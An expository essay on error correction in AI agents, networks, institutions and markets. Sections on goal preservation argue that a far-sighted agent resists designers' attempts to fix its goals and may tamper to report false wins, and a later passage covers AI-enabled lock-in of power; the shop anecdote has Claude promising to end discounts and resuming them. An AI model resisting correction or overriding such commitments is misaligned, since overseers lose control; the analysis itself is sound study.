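Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind had language models answer a question, receive advice and then answer again. Models that could see their first answer were more confident in it and less likely to change it than models that could not. But the models gave advice that contradicted them more weight than Bayes' rule justifies. An agent can therefore hold too firmly to its first answer and still overreact to criticism.

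Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested AI models for stubbornness with a method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If someone reasons well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind from their present opinion. Suppose that after thinking for longer, a model that was 70% confident in a claim moves on average to 76%, and one that was 30% confident moves to 24%. Both moves are predictable, so the model is using further thought to confirm what it already believed. They found this pattern widely, in forecasts, questions of value and reviews of academic papers.

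Training can improve self-correction. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues asked a Google model to try mathematics problems twice. Its second attempts were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first ones. After reinforcement learning on second attempts, they were 4.4 points more accurate.

Starting a new conversation can also remove an error that arose in the old one, though not one in the model's weights. Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that 15 models performed 39% worse on average when users revealed a task bit by bit over a conversation than when they gave it all at once. The models often settled on an early guess and didn't recover from it. Giving a fresh copy the same bits in a single message restored nearly all of the performance. All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may revise their answers better.

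### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent that wants to cure patients and believes in bloodletting can drop bloodletting once it learns that bled patients do worse. The goal of curing patients is different, because the agent judges its other choices by it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that almost any sufficiently advanced agent will protect such final goals. In the talk version, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning books, its future actions will destroy what it now values, so accepting the change is one of the worst things it could do by its present goal.

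An agent will find it hard to correct its own mistaken goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), by Olle Häggström, describes a hypothetical machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can think about the question, but it will judge the two goals by which one leads to more paperclips.

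Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They imagined a chess program that finds a bug through which it can replace its goal of winning with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose it earns 1 for a win, wins half its games and counts each game for 90% as much as the one before. Its expected total is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 5. If it switches, it finishes the current game properly and then has no reason to win any others. Everitt and colleagues distinguished three types of agent, which would see the switch as follows:

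| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present plan | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present plan | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The goal it will have then | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, the ignorant one is indifferent, and the realistic one refuses. Omohundro's argument thus applies only to an agent that foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. Ordinary learning isn't such a change, because in the model a single plan can include different responses to different evidence.

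Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent changes itself only in ways that are harmless to the goal it started with. If its designers made a mistake in that goal, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may change itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying things out usually makes it do worse in the short run. Preserving its goal can therefore preserve its beliefs too, since an agent that doesn't explore will miss evidence against its view of the world. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

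Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their goals. A goal could refer to its own stored form, as when an agent wants that form to have the value zero. Storing a complicated goal could take so many resources that the agent deletes the parts it doesn't expect to use. An agent could also gain by adopting a desire for revenge and showing it to others, which would make its threats believable.

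*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies this last idea to bargaining and blackmail. Suppose a rival will destroy the paperclip machine unless it comes to care about ecosystems as well. The machine would make no paperclips if destroyed but might still make 60 a year with a mixed goal, so it accepts. Because it changes its goal only to serve the old one, it will correct a mistake in the old goal only if another agent happens to demand the right correction.

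*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 article by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, also challenges the argument itself. It argues that an agent which drops a goal doesn't fail to pursue any goal it has, because by the time it stops trying, the goal is no longer its own. A critic replied in an online discussion of the article with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, since she still wants a blue wall and is choosing to do without one.

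The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she wants tomorrow. But Southan and his co-authors are right that having a goal needn't involve such a wish. One of them accepted in the discussion that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons, such as people having built it to do so. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow found that even agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias towards preserving them, though he thought such biases gave at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

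People often change their goals without planning to, for example when they have children or lose a faith. An agent that could inspect and control every change to itself would have fewer of these unplanned changes. Replacement can bring in new goals without the incumbent's consent, and an ageless agent of the realistic type would block any substitute for replacement.

### Networks that stop learning

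Newcomers are also useful if old members learn slowly, and artificial networks can become slow learners without any ageing of their hardware. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) with a long series of small tasks. In each task a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 examples. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, although the tasks hadn't become harder, it performed about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, or worse.

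Continued learning can destroy an agent's earlier gains even when its environment stays the same. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk on a floor that never changed. It improved for about three million steps, then got worse, and after twenty million it failed every time.

Part of the cause is in the network's units, the simple elements that pass signals on. A unit can reach a state in which it gives the same output whatever the input, so it contributes nothing and stops learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that up to a quarter of the units in one network had reached this state after 800 tasks. Other units became too similar to one another, and the connection weights grew large. A new network starts with small random weights and varied units, and training reduces that variety.

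The usual remedy is full replacement: engineers discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues tried replacing only a few units at a time. Their method, continual backpropagation, keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness:

usefulness = size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The method scores each unit by multiplying its output by the total of its outgoing weights, so a unit with an output of 0.9 and outgoing weights that total 0.1 scores 0.09, while one with an output of 0.5 and weights that total 4 scores 2. It resets the lowest scorer by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so that it can't disrupt the rest of the network. The new unit would then score zero and be reset next, so the method protects it for a set number of updates. March's recruits likewise needed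 time to learn the organisation's code before they could improve it.

In a test that added new kinds of picture five at a time, the method reset about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. Over about a million updates, this came to more than 5,000 resets, or about ten for each position in the layer. The useful units could stay while the least useful ones were replaced repeatedly. By the time there were 100 kinds of picture, an ordinary network that had learned continuously was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch, but the resets eliminated this loss.

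In the picture-pair tests, a standard penalty on large weights also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, without randomly replacing anything inside it. This is in tension with Dohare and colleagues' claim that only a continual injection of diversity maintains plasticity indefinitely. For the walking robot, the penalty alone made the weights so small that the robot couldn't commit to good behaviour. Resets worked better there, but Dohare and colleagues combined them with a slight penalty.

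In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues found that agents trained by reinforcement learning rely too much on their earliest experiences. Periodically resetting the last layers of an agent's network, while keeping its stored record of past experience, improved performance. The agent relearned quickly from that record, much as a newcomer might learn from a predecessor's notes.

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) studies robots that learn from each experience as it arrives. It evaluates unit resets alongside layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, and changes the measure of usefulness to favour units that still have room to change. It also cites evidence that layer normalisation reduces plasticity loss. The normalisation that Dohare and colleagues tried made plasticity loss worse, so the best repair probably depends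 on the network and the task.

Most language models avoid the problem because their developers freeze the weights before release. A deployed model adapts instead through notes and stored memories, where errors can build up in a different way. Dohare and colleagues could not run a comparable study on large language models because training even one costs millions of dollars.

### Restoring an agent's description of itself

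Some language-model agents load a file describing their character at the start of every task, and some can edit that file. Restoring an earlier version seems an easy way to undo a bad change, and Tallam (2026) tested this in a preliminary experiment in *Layered Mutability*.

The original file told an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The edited file told it to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. With the edited file in place, the agent then received a series of messages from a user who praised speed and decisiveness, and it could store these in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original file but kept the memory. A second model scored the agent's advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch, on a scale from 1 to 7:

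| Condition | Decisive, low-caveat style | Match with the file then in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original file, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file and memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the style score by 5 points, and 3.4 of them (68%) remained after the restoration. The agent no longer behaved carefully, even though the file again described it as careful.

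The experiment has no control in which the agent kept the original file throughout and received the same messages. The user had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so the memory alone might have produced the decisive style. Tallam also used only five tasks and one family of models, which supplied the judge as well.

Even so, the result shows that replacing the most visible part of an agent can leave its behaviour largely unchanged if another part holds the same tendency. Replacing both would have worked here, because the agent's weights never changed and the first row of the table shows its behaviour with the original file and no memory. But wiping the memory would also have erased anything useful in it.

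Tallam proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to supervise:

difficulty = how often it changes × its influence × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

Tallam's illustrative values for memory give 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 ÷ 0.60, or 0.61. The self-description scores 0.02, because people can read it and change it back, and the weights score 0.90. The values are guesses, but the ranking is plausible, and it means that replacement probably achieves least for the parts that are easiest to replace.

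### Changing one's mind without stepping aside

Outsiders moved into star scientists' subfields after the stars died, apparently because the stars' standing had deterred them. Suppose one of those stars had instead announced that her main theory was wrong. She would have kept her grants, laboratory and reputation, and outsiders would have faced the same rival, now working on the better theory. They might have been even less willing to enter, having lost their one advantage over her. But they could also have taken her announcement as a sign that the question was open again. The data from the study of deaths can't settle this, because they don't include which of the living stars had changed their minds.

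If a prominent scientist's standing deters others from entering her field, she would have to give some of it up, for example by moving to another field or passing her grants to someone else. A dominant AI system that corrected its own mistakes would face the same difficulty, because its users would have less reason to leave and a rival with a different approach might never attract enough of them to show what it could do.

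### Replacing parts instead of the whole

Replacing parts of an agent can restore its ability to learn, as the resets did in Dohare and colleagues' networks. It can also remove an error from a conversation or a memory if someone knows where the error is. A reset unit begins with new random weights, so replacement supplies some new starting points, but it is much less certain that this produces new hypotheses as reliably as new people do.

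Replacement can correct only the parts that its selection rule picks out. Continual backpropagation replaces the units that the network uses least, which may not be the ones that are wrong. If a network relies heavily on a mistaken assumption, the units that carry it will stay. Further training may correct those units, but replacing the least-used ones will not. Similarly, a company that dismissed only its least busy employees would keep a busy manager with a bad strategy.

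It also matters who controls the replacement rule. The researchers, not the networks, set the rate of replacement and the measure of usefulness. An agent that could choose which of its parts to replace would have Omohundro's reason to spare the part that holds its goals. Internal replacement can therefore substitute for exit in correcting goals only if someone else can impose it, and imposing it takes much the same power over the agent as shutting it down.

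If someone replaced an agent's memory, weights and goals together, little of the old agent would be left. But its replacement would keep its customers, money and reputation, so newcomers would still face an incumbent of the same size.

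## Markets and institutions whose members never have to leave

If ageless incumbents keep their wealth and standing as well as their posts, a society might stop correcting its mistakes, or stop changing at all. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest argument for this in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which they first circulated in 2022. The philosopher William MacAskill developed it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the long-term future.

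### The lock-in argument

Lock-in happens when some lasting feature of the world, such as which values the powerful hold, goes from very uncertain to nearly settled. The powerful may still be free to change their minds. In the cases that worry MacAskill most, they simply won't. The argument has four premises:

1. Death has limited how long values and power persist.
2. Digital agents need not die, and people can copy them exactly.
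3. Whoever holds power will be able to design successors who agree with them.
4. Other sources of upheaval, such as invasion, rebellion and new technology, may also end.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true if, for example, nine dictators in ten lose power in other ways and the tenth would have ruled for another forty years. The average gain is then four years, but the tenth dictator could still cause lock-in.

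The second premise is the strongest. Suppose that each stored copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of damage between checks. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, it gets the digit wrong about once in 3,400 checks, or about once in 100,000 with five copies. Copies kept in many places would also survive fires and earthquakes.

MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate his personality closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The men who succeeded the real Stalin soon freed many of his prisoners, but copies of him would probably have kept them locked up. The copies might not have cooperated, though, since they would presumably have shared his suspicion of colleagues. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed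 systems to be more reliable than copied people, because people's goals are partly selfish and copies of one person could therefore end up in conflict.

Exact copying also protects only the stored file. An agent that acts in the world has to learn, which may shift its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequent resets to a tested state, supervision by less experienced copies, and majority votes among copies that have learned different things. For hard cases, an institution could start up the original version and ask it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. But Madison came to accept a national bank, which he had once thought unconstitutional, and a court that consulted the younger Madison would have treated his later view as an error. Resets that prevent drift can also undo this kind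 of revision.

For the third premise, MacAskill borrows Planck's principle. If moral progress depends on newcomers who form their own views, people who can choose the preferences of their children and AI systems may end that progress by passing on current norms. In the toy model, this is the case where entrants copy incumbents. A dictator with such powers would not need much surveillance, because his subjects would sincerely support him. People might also lock in their own beliefs, as when a zealot chooses to become certain of a religion whatever the evidence.

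The fourth premise covers everything else that has brought down powerful people. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and an army of loyal machines would not join a rebellion. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. MacAskill adds that leaders would not need all these protections at once. A government that was fairly safe for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity.

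A government has a chance of never falling only if its risk of losing power shrinks fast enough. If the risk is 5% in each of these stretches, the government has about a 60% chance of lasting ten of them, or 10,230 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk halves with every stretch, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about a 90% chance of never falling.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such stability would be feasible, not that anyone will choose it. They are more confident that a dominant institution could store its values and defend itself than that people can build AGI that keeps its intended goals. They also think stability could be good, because people could design an institution to resist every change except a few kinds they endorse, such as changes made by democratic vote, and so make its ability to correct errors permanent.

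### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022, when he reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argued that agelessness guarantees neither control nor stable values. Ageless things such as bacteria, which biologists thought immortal until recently, can compete. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing what it does, and it decays.

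Firms and cities are weaker examples than they look, because their members do leave. A company may change its values mostly because new people join it, and that source of change would disappear if nobody left. Software is a closer comparison. In *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defends the hypothesis that as a system adapts to its surroundings, it becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had objected that some old programs have become more flexible with age. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux for one type of personal computer, and after decades of changes it now runs much of the internet and has served as the basis for Android.

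Hanson replied that programmers can change a system's content without disturbing the rest, but can't do the same with its architecture. On this view, Linux has lasted because its architecture still suits its task. When a task requires a different architecture, people usually have to start again. In an August 2025 podcast, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he still argued that large bodies of code inevitably decay. Programmers can slow the decay by reorganising old code. This takes a lot of work, though AI systems may make it easier.

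In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes an exception. Some generalist species have stayed adaptable over very long periods, although their individual members age. He guesses that this requires a large sacrifice, and he doubts that a superintelligence could improve itself for ever without making the same one. The exception may count in favour of turnover, since the species stays adaptable while all its members die.

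An agent could avoid decay by never adapting, but it would then become outdated, which is dangerous only if something else can overtake it. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Capable rivals force an agent to keep learning, at some risk to its goals and its design. Without rivals, it can safely stop, and Finnveden and colleagues say that a dominant institution could even halt technological and philosophical progress to protect its values.

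Hanson thinks MacAskill's book offers only one plausible route to such dominance, an AI that improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts this will happen. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to protect moral debate, which MacAskill favours, could itself cause lock-in. MacAskill's 2025 paper adds a route that needs no single ruler. If defence became much easier than attack, perhaps between settled star systems, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely.

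A reader commenting on a short summary of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would act on ageless agents with conflicting values. It would if the less successful agents lost something to the others. But if each could defend itself securely, they could disagree forever without correcting one another.

### Cultures that hardly ever fail

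Hanson has also come to worry that cultures now fail too rarely. In *Our Big Oops* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that cultures stay well adapted only if there are many of them and the badly adapted ones fail often enough. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. If one went wrong, war, famine or disease weakened it, and its neighbours soon replaced it. Now there are a few hundred national cultures under a single world elite, "cultures hardly ever die anymore", and activists change them faster than before.

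He thinks selection still works well on technology and business practices, which one firm can vary by itself, but badly on shared norms, such as how many children people want. Differences in birth rates are the main pressure left, and they act slowly. If the Amish, a religious community in North America with about 400,000 members, kept doubling every twenty years, they would number 13 billion in three centuries. That calculation assumes few of them ever leave or choose smaller families.

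Hanson gives no count of how often cultures used to fail, so the size of the change is uncertain. A famine could also destroy a well-run village, and a culture that spreads by having many children need not be right about anything else. He admits that the obvious remedies, such as more poverty, war and disease, would do severe harm. He suggests that human-level AI would add to the selection of cultures only if AI systems could develop cultures independently of people.

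MacAskill fears that a world with one dominant culture would stop changing, while Hanson fears that it would keep changing with nothing to remove the bad changes. In either case, the dominant culture would have no rivals that had made different choices.

### How a market corrects errors without exit

Rivals can correct an error even if nobody leaves or changes their mind. Suppose two agents start with 100 coins each and repeatedly bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The accurate agent believes this, and the mistaken agent thinks the coin is fair. Each divides its whole wealth between heads and tails in proportion to its belief, and after each toss they split the pot in proportion to what each bet on the winning side.

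On the first toss, the accurate agent puts 60 on heads and 40 on tails, and the mistaken agent puts 50 on each. Of the 200 coins, 110 are on heads, so the market's price of heads is 55%. If the coin lands heads, the accurate agent ends up with 109 coins and the mistaken one with 91. If it lands tails, they have 89 and 111.

Whatever the price, heads multiplies the mistaken agent's wealth relative to the accurate one's by 0.5/0.6, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. The average change per toss, in logarithms, is:

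0.6 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.020

The ratio of the mistaken agent's wealth to the other agent's halves about every 34 tosses. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the mistaken agent has about 12% of the wealth and the price of heads is 58.8%. This is what the report calls pure reallocation. The mistaken agent still has about an 18% chance of being ahead by luck after 100 tosses.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that the price in a market of Kelly bettors is the average of the agents' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Wealth moves between agents exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability between hypotheses. They simulated 100 agents with equal wealth and fixed beliefs about the chance of heads, spread at random between 0 and 1. After 15 tosses with 10 heads, the richest agents were those who put the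 chance at about two-thirds.

They also proved that, for any sequence of outcomes, the price's total log loss can exceed the best agent's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that agent's starting share of the wealth. A forecast's log loss is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. With 100 agents who start with equal wealth, the bound is 4.6 over the whole record, however long it gets.

A long record can slow later corrections. After 344 typical tosses, the mistaken agent has about a thousandth of the other's wealth. If someone then swaps in a fair coin, the poorer agent is right but needs about 340 more tosses to catch up. A newcomer who believed in the fair coin and brought a tenth of all the wealth would need only about 108, so entry can speed up correction even if nobody exits.

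Cautious betting also keeps the market flexible. When Beygelzimer and colleagues had every agent bet a fifth as much as the full rule recommends, wealth stayed more evenly spread. The price then behaved as if a result from 17 tosses earlier counted half as much as the latest one. The coin's odds never changed, so this only made the price less steady, but it would help the price adjust if the odds did change.

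### When the market picks the wrong winner

Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) shows when this kind of selection favours accurate beliefs. It assumes complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. In such markets, only beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run. Other things being equal, the market favours agents who learn by Bayes' rule and have not ruled out the truth.

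A draft by the same economists gives a formula for the simplest case, in which agents have fixed beliefs and total income neither shrinks to nothing nor grows without limit. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each agent a survival index:

index = ln β − Σ ρ × ln(ρ / ρᵢ)

Here β is the weight the agent puts on the next period compared with this one, ρ is the true probability of an outcome, ρᵢ is the agent's belief about it, and the sum covers all outcomes. An agent whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything. For the agent who thinks the coin is fair, the sum is 0.020, the same rate at which it lost ground above.

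Patience can matter more than accuracy. In the simplest version of the model, an agent spends the fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period. Suppose the accurate agent spends 5% between tosses and the mistaken one spends 2%. Their indexes are −0.051 and −0.040, so the accurate agent's relative wealth halves about every 63 tosses. The price moves to 50% and stays wrong. An ageless agent that needs little to live on could therefore outlast better-informed people.

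Even when everyone is equally patient, the price can become only as accurate as the most accurate belief in the market. If the true probability is 60% and nobody believes that, the price moves towards the closest belief anyone holds.

**Outside income.** Agents can't lose income that they can't stake. *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution Under Belief Heterogeneity* (Cao, 2018) shows that such income always lets agents with wrong beliefs survive. If borrowing limits also restrict what people can trade, over-optimistic agents may even prosper by speculating. An AI business with steady customer fees could similarly keep making bad bets for a long time.

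Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, modelled informed agents, who know how incomes behave, and learners, who are still finding out. With complete markets, the learners lose wealth. If markets are incomplete and agents can trade only a safe bond, the learners gain wealth and the informed agents end up at their debt limit. This can happen if the learners are too pessimistic and so save more.

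Bets settle disagreements about what will happen, not about what is good. If two agents have the same beliefs and patience but different goals, neither gains wealth relative to the other however long they trade. If the agent with worse goals forecasts better, its goals gain influence. This fits a remark by Finnveden and colleagues, who expect competition between values to stop if AI systems pursue any goal equally well. Trading among ageless agents might then correct the market's forecasts indefinitely while its values stayed the same.

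Correction by betting can also hurt the people who bet. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) describe two traders, one who thinks an event has a 60% chance and one who thinks it has a 40% chance. Each bets so that they will have 0.6 units if the outcome they think more likely occurs and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the true chance is between about 45% and 55%, both would be better off with 0.5 for certain. They conclude that limits on trade can sometimes be worthwhile, though such limits would also leave mistaken traders with more influence over prices.

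### Rivals, rescues and a dominant agent

The coin market can show how much depends on who competes and who pays. Its agents are all ageless and equally patient, and they never change their beliefs.

| Who bets on the coin | Price of heads at the start | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate and a mistaken agent with equal wealth and hard budgets | 55% | 60% |
| The same two agents, but an outsider refunds the mistaken agent's losses | 55% | About 52% on average |
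| A mistaken agent with 99.9% of the wealth, and an accurate rival with the rest | 50.01% | 60%, though it takes about 340 tosses to reach 55% |
| The same dominant agent, which forbids its rival to bet | 50% | 50% |

Rescue leaves the price worse than it was at the start. The mistaken agent keeps its winnings and gets its losses back, so it ends up with more than four-fifths of the wealth on average. It doesn't get everything, because there is less left to win as its rival shrinks. In practice the result would probably be worse still, because an agent that expected refunds would have no reason to spread its bets, much as Kornai's managers had little reason to avoid bad investments.

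A dominant agent's size alone doesn't prevent the market from correcting its error. A rival with a thousandth of its wealth can eventually move the price if the rival is allowed to bet and keep its winnings. The dominant agent can make its error permanent only by preventing those bets. Banning opposition parties or independent newspapers has a similar effect in politics.

Hard budgets don't correct a mistake that all the rivals share. If both agents thought the coin was fair, neither would win anything from the other, and the price would stay at 50%. Rival AI models often give the same wrong answers, so a market full of them could be very competitive and still correct few errors.

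### Programs nobody can stop and shops run by AI

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. It runs as written whenever someone sends it a valid request. If its authors gave nobody the power to change it, it can keep running without them for as long as the blockchain does.

Uniswap, a digital currency exchange, released its first smart contracts for trading in 2018 and better versions later. Nobody can alter or close the first version, but almost all trading has moved to its successors. The old design lost its influence without exiting, like the mistaken agent in the coin market.

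Users find it harder to leave a faulty system when the error has locked up their money. In November 2017 someone accidentally destroyed shared code that many digital wallets from the company Parity depended on. This froze more than 500,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, then worth about $150 million. The owners proposed a change to Ethereum's rules that would have released the money, but the network did not adopt it.

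In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether. Most users switched to a new version of Ethereum's transaction record that returned the money, while a minority kept the old one, now called Ethereum Classic. Enough users acting together may therefore overrule a smart contract that no individual can stop.

Governments find such programs hard to control. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital payments come from, and said that criminals had used it to launder billions of dollars. Its main contracts kept running, because in 2020 their developers had given up the power to change them. In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction unchangeable contracts as property, since nobody could own them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in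 March 2025.

AI-run businesses have so far depended much more on people. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. Claude sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to almost everyone. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount, Claude said it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

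The shop stayed open because Anthropic covered the loss. Later that year Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic thought the procedures might have helped most. The shop improved because people outside it revised its tools and procedures and replaced its models.

A business with no owner would have nobody to do this. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that company law may already allow a company to continue after its last owner leaves, with its founding agreement binding it to follow a program. Other lawyers dispute this. Such a company could still go bankrupt if it had creditors and nobody covered its losses.
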